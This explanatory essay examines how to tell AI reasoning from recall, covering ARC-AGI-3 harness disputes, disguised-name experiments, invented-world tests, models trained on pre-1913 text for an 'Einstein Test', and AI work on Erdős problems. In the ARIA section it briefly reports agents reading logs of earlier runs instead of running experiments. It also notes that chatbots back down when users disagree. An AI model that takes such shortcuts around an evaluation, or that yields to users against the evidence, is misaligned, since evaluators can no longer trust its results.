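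Without such a harness, the best score at release was 0.50%, also from Opus 4.6, according to the April version of the paper. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a best score of 0.37% at the launch, when scores were compared with the second-best of ten human players. By late July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the harness that ARC Prize uses for every model, and 99.9% with another.

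### Is a better memory human help?

The dispute over those two figures began in July with an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored only 7.8% on the private games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of that low score to the harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had a record of its moves but not of the reasoning behind them. When the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarises old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

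ARC Prize then tested Astra both ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for each level of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it replies:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's own memory settings |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
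| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The effort level hardly mattered with OpenAI's memory settings but mattered a lot on the standard harness, where Astra oddly did better with no private reasoning than with a little. Perhaps a model that can't reason in private does more of its thinking in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. This guess fits OpenAI's diagnosis.

People who count the memory settings as human help can point to ARC Prize's aim for the test, which is to measure the intelligence of the model, not of the engineers who prepared it for the games. With the Duke harness, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game and 0% on another, so the strategy that people had built in didn't transfer. The standard harness leaves the model to decide what is worth writing down, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should manage under those conditions. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from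 a harness, not the model* adds that the 99.9% score belongs to an assembled system. TNW considers 62.7% against Sol's 7.8% the fair comparison between the two models, because both scores come from the standard harness.

The settings, however, contain no information about the games, and any developer can use them. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet himself rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but allows general settings that are open to everyone, as long as testers report them along with the cost. Erasing a model's reasoning after every move also gives it a handicap that the human players didn't have, since they remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier.

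The second answer seems better for telling reasoning from recall. The settings are human input, since people designed them, but they supply memory and no ideas about how to win. If Astra worked out the rules of a game, it did so regardless of which harness kept its notes. The standard harness is still useful for comparing models from different companies, and its notes are readable, whereas the reasoning that OpenAI's settings carry from one move to the next is hidden even from ARC Prize.

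### Did Astra meet the games for the first time?

With its own memory settings and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. We would expect such a high score from excellent reasoning, but also from familiarity with the games, because a player who already knew the rules would not need to use actions to explore. The test can only distinguish reasoning from recall if the games are unfamiliar.

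The private games probably weren't in anyone's training data, but similar games may have been. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public, so it could have trained the model on games of that kind. ARC Prize credited the model's record score to better reasoning. But Opus 5 improved much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. In a game with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move. In one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on the genre, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used. Astra came out more than five months after ARC-AGI-3, so it could also have been trained on similar games.

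Astra's notes are some evidence against simple recall. It tracked the state of each game in its own shorthand, with entries such as "retract10 to2" for a planned change to one mechanism. In a separate setup that let it write programs, it built a route-finder for a maze game, added rules for combat and moving guards as it encountered them, and compared its predictions with what happened next. A system reciting a known solution would have little need to do this. Training on similar games could have taught Astra these habits, but Astra would still have had to work out the rules of each particular game.

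ARC Prize said at the launch that mastering the benchmark would not prove that a system is AGI, and it still held that position in September. The games are small and behave the same way every time. A designer chose a fixed goal for each one, so the player has to discover the goal but never decide what is worth doing. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) also uses the ARC tasks to diagnose how systems adapt, and does not treat them as a definition of reasoning.

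### Hiding the names

A tester can take a real problem and remove whatever would let a model recognise it, rather than invent a new one. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), a paper mainly about how to check automated discoveries, includes a small experiment of this kind. It used cases with two competing explanations, such as Einstein's relativity and Hendrik Lorentz's theory, which kept an undetectable aether. The model had to pick the reinterpretation, the explanation that changed the meaning of the existing description.

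The model was an open one from OpenAI with 20 billion adjustable numbers. It saw each case with the real names, then with every name replaced, and then with the names replaced and the statistics removed too. It answered each version 12 times, and guessing would give 50%:

| Case | Real names | Names replaced | Names replaced, no statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
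| Relativity or Lorentz's aether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or ordinary twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two constructed cases | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| **All 60 trials** | **87%** | **48%** | **53%** |

The model did far better than chance when the names were included, but only about as well as chance when they were replaced. The obvious explanation is that it remembered who had turned out to be right. Relativity seems to be an exception only because replacing the names didn't disguise it, since the formula (1 − v²)^(−1/2) is recognisable whatever the letters stand for. Excluding relativity, the model was right in only 17 of 48 trials (35%) with the names replaced.

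The constructed cases make the obvious reading less secure, because the model's accuracy on them fell from 83% to 25% even though they had no history to remember. Perhaps they were close enough to real physics that the names helped the model recall something. But replacing names may also make a problem harder to follow. *Null Controls* mentions earlier research in which renaming changed models' scores on primary-school arithmetic, which has no famous answers to recall. People might also do worse if every technical term in a problem became a meaningless label.

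The experiment shows very little about AI in general. Its 60 trials are five cases repeated 12 times each, and the model is small by current standards. A larger model might recognize the disguised cases, or it might reason well enough to solve them without the names, and its score alone wouldn't show which. The paper doesn't claim that the result extends beyond these five cases.

Mishra, Sahu and colleagues set a harder task in *AInstein*, presented at a NeurIPS workshop in 2025. They rewrote landmark discoveries as puzzles without the field's vocabulary and had models reconstruct the solution. Producing a solution is better evidence of reasoning than choosing between two, because a lucky guess is much less likely. However, whoever writes such a puzzle knows the answer, and that affects which facts they include. The original discoverer had to find out which facts mattered, so a solver who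 receives only the relevant ones has already had a lot of help, even if the puzzle contains no telltale names.

### Worlds with invented laws

If a machine might recall any real discovery it is tested on, a tester can invent a world and have the machine discover its laws. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes such a test. ARIA, a British research-funding agency, built an automated scientist called Albert, made up of several AI agents. One explores, one proposes hypotheses, one chooses which to test, and one runs the experiment. They repeat this for up to 24 hours in a simulated world with three to six instruments.

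ARIA made five worlds, for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships, each with about five laws unlike those on Earth. In June 2026, it reported these results for two of the newest models it had tried:

| World | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | All 5 rules | 2 rules |
| Causal relationships | All but one | All |
| Ecology, physics and genetics | At most 3 of 5 in each | At most 3 of 5 in each |

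Nobody could have looked these laws up, so GPT-5.5's result in chemistry is good evidence that a model can find a rule by experiment. Relying on real chemistry would have misled it. But the scoring was generous. ARIA ran each model three times in each world and counted only the best run, so a model that found one, two and four rules would get credit for four. It also didn't penalize wrong rules. A theory with five true laws and twenty false ones would get full marks, although a scientist who submitted it couldn't say which five to believe. The scores are therefore closer to a model's best performance than to what anyone could rely on. Even so, there were rules in ecology, physics and genetics that no model found.

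Early runs also showed that inventing the laws doesn't prevent contamination. When logs from previous attempts were visible, agents sometimes tried to read them instead of doing the experiments. ARIA considers this reasonable, since old logs are useful evidence, but it meant that the runs were no longer independent, so ARIA sealed each run off from the others. It also keeps the details of the worlds secret so that they don't end up in training data, which means that outsiders can't judge how strange the laws are. ARIA also warns that when a model helps design a world, another model may be able to guess the laws it invents.

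### When real physics gets in the way

Zhang published a more closely controlled study with three worlds in July 2026. In the easiest, force produces speed instead of acceleration, so a block reaches full speed as soon as someone pulls it and stops as soon as they let go. The second follows Aristotle's mechanics, in which heavier things fall faster and smoke rises because its natural place is above. In the third, Decay World, every measurable quantity shrinks by 1% per second, including the swing of a pendulum and the temperature of a cup.

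Models received 10 to 12 observations in everyday language and had to find the rules without using terms such as "energy" or "acceleration". They then rewrote the rules so that someone else could apply them, predicted what would happen in new situations and reviewed their own work. Each stage was a new session, and only the text from earlier stages carried over. Zhang pre-registered the study: he fixed the prompts and pass criteria before collecting any results, so he couldn't loosen them afterwards.

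Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each made five attempts per world. Of the 15 attempts in each world, 6 passed in the first world, 6 in Aristotle's and none in Decay World. In the first world, three of GPT-5.5's attempts had the right rules and predictions but failed because the rules were badly organised. Judged on content alone, 9 of the 15 attempts in that world would have passed.

The models' mistakes are more informative than the totals. In four of its five attempts in the first world, Gemini reverted to the real law, that force produces acceleration, even though the observations contradicted it. Of the models' 60 numerical predictions in Decay World, none had the wrong direction of change, but 23 had the wrong value, typically because a model had used a relation from ordinary physics.

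For example, a weight on a spring might start with a swing of 10 cm that shrinks by 1% per second. After 100 seconds, the swing would be 10 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 3.7 cm. A model that assumes the *energy* shrinks by 1% per second would instead get about 6 cm, because in real physics a spring's energy is proportional to the square of its swing. Nothing in the observations suggests 6 cm, so an answer like that must come from physics the model learned elsewhere. In an ordinary exam, a right answer could come from either reasoning or recall, and the answer alone doesn't show which.

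The other 37 predictions were right, and no textbook contains them. But the models may have recognised the mathematics, since a steady 1% loss works like compound interest in reverse. Aristotle's world is less useful for telling reasoning from recall, because many textbooks describe his mechanics and a model could pass by recognising it. It does test whether a model can set aside those textbooks' corrections of Aristotle.

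Zhang also found that the models were poor at detecting their own mistakes. In 22 of the 30 attempts that contained an error in the rules or predictions, the model's review reported no error. This also matters for independence, because a machine that can't detect its own errors needs someone else to check its work.

Five attempts per model are too few to rank the models, as Zhang acknowledges, and all three have since been superseded. Two AI judges marked the answers, and a person settled their disagreements. In those cases, the Claude judge agreed with the person on 10 of 12 answers about the first world but only 3 of 17 about Aristotle's, so a single AI judge could have produced quite different results. Neither Zhang nor ARIA reports how people do in the same worlds. Physics students might also fall back on familiar formulas, and we wouldn't conclude that they can't reason.

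### What a pass would establish

A machine that masters private games it has never seen can work out rules and goals from experience. But it may have practiced on similar games, so to credit general reasoning, we would need it to do equally well on kinds of games that didn't exist when its developers trained it. Even then, the result would apply only to small, predictable worlds in which every problem has a solution.

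Passing a disguised historical test would establish less, because the tester can't be sure that the disguise worked. A pass would show that the model doesn't need the names, but the model might still have recognized the episode from a formula or the structure of the problem. The result would be more convincing if the same model also solved invented problems of similar difficulty, disguised in the same way.

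Passing a test in an invented world is the best evidence that a machine did not recall the answer, provided that the tester penalises wrong rules and keeps the machine from seeing earlier attempts. The machine may still have remembered a method, such as changing one thing at a time or fitting a curve, but applying a remembered method can still count as reasoning. A pass is weaker evidence of creation, because somebody wrote the laws of each world before the machine found them, just as somebody designed the solution to each game, so a discovery there can be new only to the machine.

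## Could a model trained only on old texts rediscover relativity?

A real scientific discovery is a better test of reasoning and creation together than an invented world, because it was worth making and nobody knew the answer beforehand. But today's models are trained on text about every famous discovery, and they can sometimes recognise one even when the names are disguised. To avoid this, developers running the Einstein Test train a new model only on text from before a discovery, then see whether it can make the discovery itself.

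The best-known version comes from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. On 17 February 2026, at the Indian Institute of Science, an interviewer asked him what ability would convince him that a system was AGI. IISc's *Fireside Chat* (2026), a transcript of the event, records his answer. He would train a system with a knowledge cutoff of about 1911, meaning that its training data is supposed to contain no later text, and see whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915 (the transcript prints 1950, an obvious slip). Hassabis said that today's systems couldn't pass and that AGI of this kind was still a few years away. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reported the proposal as the "Einstein Test". He had raised the idea before. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed* quotes him asking whether a system that plays Go like a world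 champion could have invented Go.

Einstein published two theories of relativity. Special relativity (1905) holds that the laws of physics and the speed of light are the same for all observers who move at a constant speed in a straight line, and it implies that moving clocks run slow. General relativity (1915) describes gravity as a curvature of space and time.

Hassabis's 1911 cutoff would leave much of Einstein's own work in the training data, including all of special relativity and the equivalence principle, which he published in 1907. This principle states that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, so a person in a sealed box can't tell whether the box is standing on the Earth or accelerating through space. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, treats this idea as the decisive creative step and much of the later work as a search for the right mathematics.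 If that is right, a model trained on texts up to 1911 would already have the hardest part. A cutoff before the 1907 paper would better test whether a model can create new ideas, and one at the start of 1905 would test whether it could find special relativity.

### A protocol for the test

In May 2026, five researchers turned the idea into a protocol that could use any major discovery:

1. The developers submit the system's design, specification and training procedure to a testing team.
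2. A committee of experts chooses a historical breakthrough that the developers don't know about in advance.
3. The experts assemble everything known before the breakthrough and nothing from after it. The system may train on this material and consult it during the test, and the testers check that it has had no other source of knowledge.
4. The testing team explains which unsolved problems the scientists of the time faced.
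5. The system may ask for experimental results. Experts acting as its research assistants supply them if the experiment was possible at the time. If it wasn't, the system may design a different one, and the experts see that somebody carries it out.
6. The test ends when the system announces a solution, insists on a wrong one or gives up. The experts then compare its answer with the historical one, and it passes if the two are formally equivalent or its own is better.

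Choosing the discovery in secret improves on Hassabis's version, because a developer who knows that the answer will be general relativity can favour curved geometry in the training without adding a word written after 1911. The rule about wrong answers also helps, because the system has to recognise which of its theories is right and can't submit ten thousand for the experts to choose from. But the five researchers leave the limits on time and computing power undecided, and if a developer could enter ten thousand copies of the system, the experts would again be choosing among its theories.

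People contribute to every step. If independence allows human training data and design but rules out help with the task itself, their part in the first three steps doesn't matter much. The opening explanation in step 4 is more of a problem. The researchers warn that it could become a "guiding hand" by highlighting facts whose importance became clear only later, and their own example shows how easily this can happen. For special relativity, they suggest asking the system to explain time dilation or the behaviour of light. But time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks, was not an observation that physicists before 1905 were struggling to explain. As Zahavy recounts, Poincaré and others considered the altered time in the equations fictitious. Einstein's radical step was to accept it as time itself, and a request to explain time dilation would reveal that step to the system.

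It would be safer to ask why experiments had failed to detect the Earth's motion through the aether, the medium that supposedly carried light. Even this question shows the system which of many open problems is worth working on. The choice of problem gives away more for general relativity, because Newton's theory of gravity worked extremely well and hardly anyone was looking for a replacement. The testers could reduce this help by listing many problems from the period, including some that led nowhere, and letting the system choose.

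The research assistants seem a smaller concern, because the results they supply come from nature. Still, they decide which experiments were possible at the time, and they know which ones turned out to matter. If they readily supplied a measurement of starlight passing close to the Sun but turned down most other requests, the system might infer that this measurement was important.

Judging the answer also takes more than checking its equations. By 1904 Hendrik Lorentz had published the central equations of special relativity, although he kept the aether. A system could copy them from its training texts and come very close to the form of Einstein's theory without having his idea, so the judges would have to look at how it interpreted the equations. They would also have to decide how to treat original theories that turned out to be wrong. In 1913 Gunnar Nordström published a theory of gravity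 consistent with special relativity. Later observations ruled it out, so he would fail the test even though he had reasoned and created something.

### Models trained on old books

Several developers have already trained models on old text alone, which is the central part of the test. Michael Hla's Machina Mirabilis is the attempt aimed most directly at physics. Its model, GPT-1900, has 3.29 billion parameters. Hla's model card, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, describes four stages of training. The model learns first from general text written before 1900, then from physics texts of the same period. Next it learns to follow instructions. Finally, reinforcement learning aimed at discovery favours the answers that score well.

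According to the card, the standard version of the underlying model "includes some post-1900 data", which would cast doubt on any striking result, so this pipeline starts from a stricter version. Scoring the model's attempts at physics in the last stage also needs care. If the person or program doing the scoring gives higher scores to answers closer to Einstein's, the model can learn where to look without having read his work.

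Hla also trained a model of the same size with a later cutoff. It learned from about 40 billion tokens (words or word fragments) in books and newspapers printed before 1905, according to mhla's *GPT-1905*. Its training data covers Planck's early work and Lorentz's theory of the electron but not special relativity, so it has the right starting point for rediscovering the theory. Neither model card reports such a rediscovery. Both models can take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, perhaps 1,500 words, which is less than most physics papers contain.

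A larger model, talkie, has 13 billion adjustable numbers and learned from 260 billion tokens of mostly English text from before 1931. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) mention Hassabis's question, but talkie can't help answer it because relativity was already famous by 1930. They propose testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions instead, such as a helicopter patented in 1935 or the computing machines described in Alan Turing's 1936 paper.

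So far they have reported on a simpler question, whether models that know nothing of digital computers can learn to program. They showed models trained on pre-1931 text a few example functions in Python, a modern programming language, and gave them 100 attempts at each new problem. The models did far worse than similar ones trained on the web. Every correct solution was either a single line or a small change to one of the examples. The best one decoded a simple cipher. Given the encoding program, which shifted each letter forward five places, the model changed a plus sign to a minus. That is a real inference about something that didn't exist in 1930, but it only required changing one character, and with 100 attempts luck may have helped.

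TypewriterLM has the training cutoff best suited to general relativity. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) present the model, which has 7.24 billion adjustable numbers, in *A Language Model from 1913*. Its 54 billion training tokens come almost entirely from books in Harvard's libraries. Luo and colleagues name the Einstein Test as one use for such a model, but they tested theirs on more ordinary abilities. The table compares its results on multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren with those of two models trained on modern text. Most questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%.

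| Model | Cutoff | Adjustable numbers | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.55 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

On the harder questions, GPT-1900 did no better than guessing and TypewriterLM only slightly better. Nobody would expect models with such low scores to come up with a new theory of gravity, so if one of them fails the Einstein Test, we can't infer anything about whether a stronger model could pass.

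The models are a little better than the table suggests, because the modern English in the questions also lowers their scores. Luo and colleagues rewrote part of another test, about everyday situations, in nineteenth-century prose. GPT-1900's score rose from 32.3% to 36.0%, while GPT-2 XL's fell from 48.2% to 41.2%. Levine and colleagues similarly compared talkie with a twin trained on web text, and found that removing questions that made no sense from the viewpoint of 1930 roughly halved the gap in knowledge between them.

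### Is there enough old text?

These models are weak mainly because people hadn't written enough by 1913, or at least because not enough of their writing has survived in a usable form. Scanning software makes many mistakes with old print. In experiments by Levine and colleagues, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions achieved only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computing. Simple automatic cleaning raised that to about 70%.

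The language of the training texts also limits the test. Einstein published in German, and the mathematics of curved space that he needed was mostly in German, French and Italian. TypewriterLM was trained only on English sources, and talkie mostly on English ones. An English collection probably wouldn't contain the 1907 paper with the equivalence principle, which makes the test stricter, but it would also lack much of the work Einstein built on.

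Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. A model meant to rediscover relativity may have less to train on, because their estimate includes texts published through the end of 1930. Better transcription and texts in other languages would add to the supply, but it would still be limited to what people had written by 1905.

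Besides more text, training on problems whose answers a program can check may make such a model stronger. Much of the recent progress in reasoning has come from this kind of training, and problems in algebra or geometry need not draw on anything discovered after 1905. Modern people would have to write the problems and the checking program, and avoid choosing the geometry that Einstein needed. Even so, this would help the model much less than reading about relativity would.

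### What leaks through

Levine and colleagues describe models like theirs as "contamination-free by construction", but their own results show that keeping later information out is difficult. When someone asked talkie who was president of the United States in 1936, it named Franklin Roosevelt and listed some of his laws. It also had information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. They had filtered its training text with a program that looks for anachronistic phrases, but such a filter can miss modern introductions and footnotes in old books, or books with the wrong date in a library catalogue. Modern transcription software makes fewer mistakes than older software, but it sometimes inserts modern facts into passages it can't read reliably.

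Luo and colleagues measured leakage with 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines for the years 1700 to 2025. Their first measure was surprise, or how improbable a model finds the description of an event, in bits per byte (roughly, per letter):

surprise = −log₂(probability of the text) / length in bytes

A model that gives a 100-byte sentence a probability of 1 in 2¹⁵⁰ has a surprise of 1.5 bits per byte. If the cutoff has worked, surprise should rise for events after it. It did for the historical models, but stayed about level for Llama 3.1, a modern model. But an average like this can easily hide a few leaked facts.

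They therefore also asked the models directly about 1,744 of the events. Under strict marking, the model had to give the right year and say something correct that wasn't in the question. Relaxed marking ignored the year. These are the results for versions trained to answer questions:

| Model | Events before cutoff: strict | Relaxed | Events after cutoff: strict | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
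| TypewriterLM | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| talkie | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |

The leakage figures are less reassuring when compared with how well the models recall events from before their cutoffs. TypewriterLM's 0.1% is about one correct answer out of 1,168 later events, but the model gave strictly correct answers for only about one in sixteen earlier events. If it recalls leaked events at the same rate, one correct answer suggests that about sixteen events leaked into its training data. The true number could be higher, since a leaked event probably appears in fewer books than an event from before the cutoff. The Einstein Test would need a stronger model, which would also make better use of whatever had leaked.

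Luo and colleagues found the source of two leaks, one about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the other about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. Both came from publications that began before 1913 and continued long afterwards, which the catalogue dated by their first year. This is a concern for a physics test because scientific journals also run for many years. A journal founded in 1880 could bring in forty years of articles on relativity under the date 1880.

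Modern AI can also leak relativity into a model's training, because it can pass on a habit of treating time as relative without mentioning Einstein. To turn talkie into a chatbot, Levine and colleagues had one of Anthropic's Claude models judge its answers and another hold practice conversations with it. Both Claude models were trained on text that covers relativity. Luo and colleagues were stricter, allowing an answer in TypewriterLM's main training for conversation only if almost all its words came from a passage printed before 1913. Claude helped write the questions, but not freely worded answers. According to their paper, GPT-1900 was trained on answers that modern models had written without any such limit.

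Leakage is a practical problem, but it doesn't justify abandoning the test. If a historical model produced something like general relativity, people could search its training text for Einstein's name, his equations or the bending of starlight. Luo and colleagues could trace their leaks because they had the whole collection.

### Can a language model make the leap?

Zahavy thinks better data wouldn't be enough. In a letter to a friend, Einstein described discovery as a cycle in which a scientist jumps from experience to basic assumptions, works out their consequences by logic, and checks these against experience. Zahavy's title refers to that jump, which he argues LLMs can't make.

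His argument uses three kinds of inference distinguished by the philosopher Charles Peirce. Deduction applies a rule to a case. If rain wets the street and it is raining, the street will be wet. Induction finds a rule in many cases, as when someone notices the street was wet after each of fifty showers. Abduction proposes an explanation for something puzzling. If the street is wet on a dry morning, it may have rained overnight or a pipe may have burst.

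In Zahavy's view, induction can't account for general relativity, because the data gave physicists no reason to look for it. A program that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have found almost no errors in Newton's theory. Physicists had confirmed to about one part in a billion that the mass that resists a push equals the mass that gravity pulls on. The theory's one known fault was a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit, which many astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet they named Vulcan.

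Deduction can't account for the theory either, since it needs assumptions to start from. Zahavy grants that a current LLM could plausibly derive general relativity if given the physical assumptions Einstein had in 1915. He lists seven, including the equivalence principle and the requirement that the new theory agree with Newton's where gravity is weak. In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came very close to the right equations but rejected them, wrongly believing that they didn't give Newton's law in simple cases, and lost two years as a result. A machine that tried dropping each assumption in turn might have found the mistake sooner.

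That leaves abduction. Einstein recalled that the equivalence principle came to him when he imagined someone falling from a roof and feeling no gravity. Zahavy thinks this took a simulation of physical experience, which a system that has only processed text lacks. He calls LLMs "structurally incapable" of this abductive jump and recommends connecting them to simulated worlds where they can act. They could, for instance, cut the cable of a lift and see what happens to the things inside.

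Zahavy's conclusion is stronger than his argument supports. He himself says that Chollet's ARC puzzles require abduction, because two to five examples are too few for induction and there are no instructions to deduce from. Models that solve such puzzles must therefore be capable of some abduction, even if practice on similar puzzles has made it easier. He replies that the puzzles capture the logical leap Einstein made but not the physical imagination behind it, which is a much narrower claim than the one in his title.

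It also isn't clear that other physicists missed the idea because they lacked physical experience. Everyone knows what it feels like to drop something or miss a step, yet nobody drew Einstein's conclusion for more than two centuries after Newton. The puzzle was also available in print, since Newton's theory contained two kinds of mass that were always equal and didn't explain why. The equality caused no wrong predictions, but a reader looking for unexplained coincidences could have found it. Zahavy could answer that experience is necessary but not sufficient, and one case study can't settle whether that's true. An experiment might help. Researchers could let one model explore falling lifts in a simulator that follows Newton's laws, which would reveal no physics from after 1905, and compare it with a model that had only read about falling.

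### Having ideas and choosing among them

Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, agree with Zahavy that AI hasn't yet produced a theory in the way Einstein did. They sort discoveries in physics into new solutions, such as a prediction or a device; new equations, such as Kepler's laws; and new frameworks or principles, such as general relativity. AI has contributed to the first two. Their table has only a question mark for AI's contributions to the third, although they cite Machina Mirabilis as a recent attempt at Hassabis's test.

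They explain the gap differently, however. In their view, AI systems are creative enough, as some recent results in mathematics suggest, and any program that can search through enough possibilities can easily produce new ideas. The hard part is judging which idea is worth years of work. A physicist has to estimate how difficult an idea will be to develop, whether it will be useful and whether anyone could test it. Good physicists often judge this by intuition, which they rarely write down, so a model has little text to learn it from. Hassabis similarly said at the Indian Institute of Science that scientific taste is probably the hardest thing for machines to imitate.

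Shalyt and colleagues think ordinary training makes this worse because it rewards answers that look sensible to most experts, and revolutionary ideas usually don't. Einstein worked on relativity for a decade, but a chatbot usually backs down when a user says the whole field disagrees.

Shalyt and colleagues also suggest a way around the lack of prediction errors. A system could adopt provisional assumptions, work out their consequences with algebra software, and treat any contradiction as an error to reduce. Einstein had such a contradiction to work with, because Newton's gravity acts instantly across any distance, while special relativity allows nothing to travel faster than light. Zahavy accepts that an AI could find this kind of conflict in the literature, but he doubts that it could work out which assumptions to change by logic alone. The method is still a proposal, but it weakens his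 claim that a learning system would have had nothing to learn from.

Models trained on old text could help to decide between the two explanations. Researchers could ask a capable model with a cutoff in early 1907 for a thousand possible principles of gravity. If none resembled the equivalence principle, that would support Zahavy. If the principle appeared deep in the list among useless suggestions, the model could produce the idea but not recognise its value, as Shalyt and colleagues would expect. A person with hindsight would have to pick it out, so this wouldn't be an independent discovery, but it would show which ability the model lacked.

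### A test that almost everyone fails

Every physicist alive in 1911 except Einstein would have failed Hassabis's test, although David Hilbert came close. It would be strange to conclude that the rest lacked general intelligence. Hassabis wants AGI to pass the test eventually because he defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities that people have, and a human brain produced general relativity. But this definition requires AGI to match the best that humanity has managed in every field, which no single person does.

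Passing the test would not be enough for AGI by his own definition either. He complained in the same conversation that current systems win gold medals at the mathematics Olympiad but fail at simple problems worded in an unusual way. A machine might rediscover relativity and still have gaps like that. It would have met the requirement to reason and create, but only in one field and with an idea that was new to it but already known to physicists.

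Einstein didn't work independently of human input. The equivalence principle occurred to him while he was writing a survey of relativity that another physicist, Johannes Stark, had commissioned. Grossmann introduced him to the mathematics of curvature, and knowing that Hilbert was working on the same problem spurred him on in the final month. The five researchers' protocol would give a machine experimental data but no collaborator like Grossmann, so in that respect it is stricter than the conditions Einstein worked under.

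The test would be more informative if it measured how much help a model needed, as in Feng and colleagues' assisted evaluation, where a helper adds a little more assistance after each failure. Testers could start with a model trained on texts up to early 1907 and give it a list of that year's open problems. If it failed, they could point it towards gravity, then give it the equivalence principle, and finally all seven assumptions on Zahavy's list. A model that succeeded only at the last stage would have done what Zahavy already considers plausible. One that needed nothing beyond the equivalence principle would have matched most of what Einstein, with Grossmann's help, achieved between 1912 and 1915.

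## How independent were recent AI discoveries?

The Einstein Test requires keeping a model ignorant of an answer that everybody else knows. That difficulty mostly disappears if the model solves a problem nobody has solved, because no textbook can contain the answer. In 2026, AI companies announced hundreds of results they described as new, nearly all in mathematics. But these were not controlled tests, so we have to work out afterwards whether people chose the problem, supplied the key facts, steered the work, picked out the result or checked it.

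### Open problems in mathematics

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems, which are questions posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing the problems, replied that GPT-5 had found published solutions he hadn't known about. His site listed a problem as open if he knew of no solution. The search was useful, but mathematicians had already solved the problems. SiliconANGLE (2026) mentioned Weil's claim when OpenAI announced more results in August 2026.

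Bloom later chose the problems for a stricter test. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) explains that the test was meant to add some rigour to the use of Erdős problems, which had become a popular but informal yardstick for AI. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* describes 68 problems, all still open in August 2026, that Bloom picked from 652 for their difficulty and mathematical interest. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step of a proof. According to Epoch AI, each model gets one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

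GPT-6 Astra, tested before its release, solved only two of the 68 problems, or 3%, but those two solutions are unusually good evidence of independence. People chose the problems and expressed them in Lean, and Astra had learned its mathematics from human writing. But nobody steered it during the attempt, and the checker separated the good proof from the bad ones without human help. Every known solution is also more recent than the latest published knowledge cutoff of any model tested. Someone might still find an old paper that Bloom missed, as GPT-5 did. Otherwise, Astra was in much the same position as a researcher whose supervisor has assigned a problem.

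Astra reportedly solved five of the 68 problems across all its attempts, using more than $220,000 of computing, or over $44,000 per solution. The official run cost at most $20,400, or $10,200 per solution. By late October 2026, people and AI systems had solved a total of 17 of the problems.

OpenAI's August announcement was harder to judge because it reported only successes. An internal version of Astra had solved ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science whose main results hadn't improved in at least a decade. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, put the cost at less than $2,000 a problem and pointed out that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many other problems it had spent that much on and failed to solve.

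Suppose a model has a 3% chance of solving each problem of a certain difficulty. A company that runs it on 100 such problems can expect three successes and has a 95% chance of at least one. If the company publishes only the successes, readers can't distinguish this model from one that solved three problems out of three.

Unreported failures matter less for judging whether a particular proof was the machine's own work, because nobody writes a long, correct proof by luck. If a program rejects the failed attempts, no person has supplied the judgement either, as a mathematician would by reading ten thousand attempts to find one good idea. The number of attempts mainly shows how reliable the model is and how much its successes cost.

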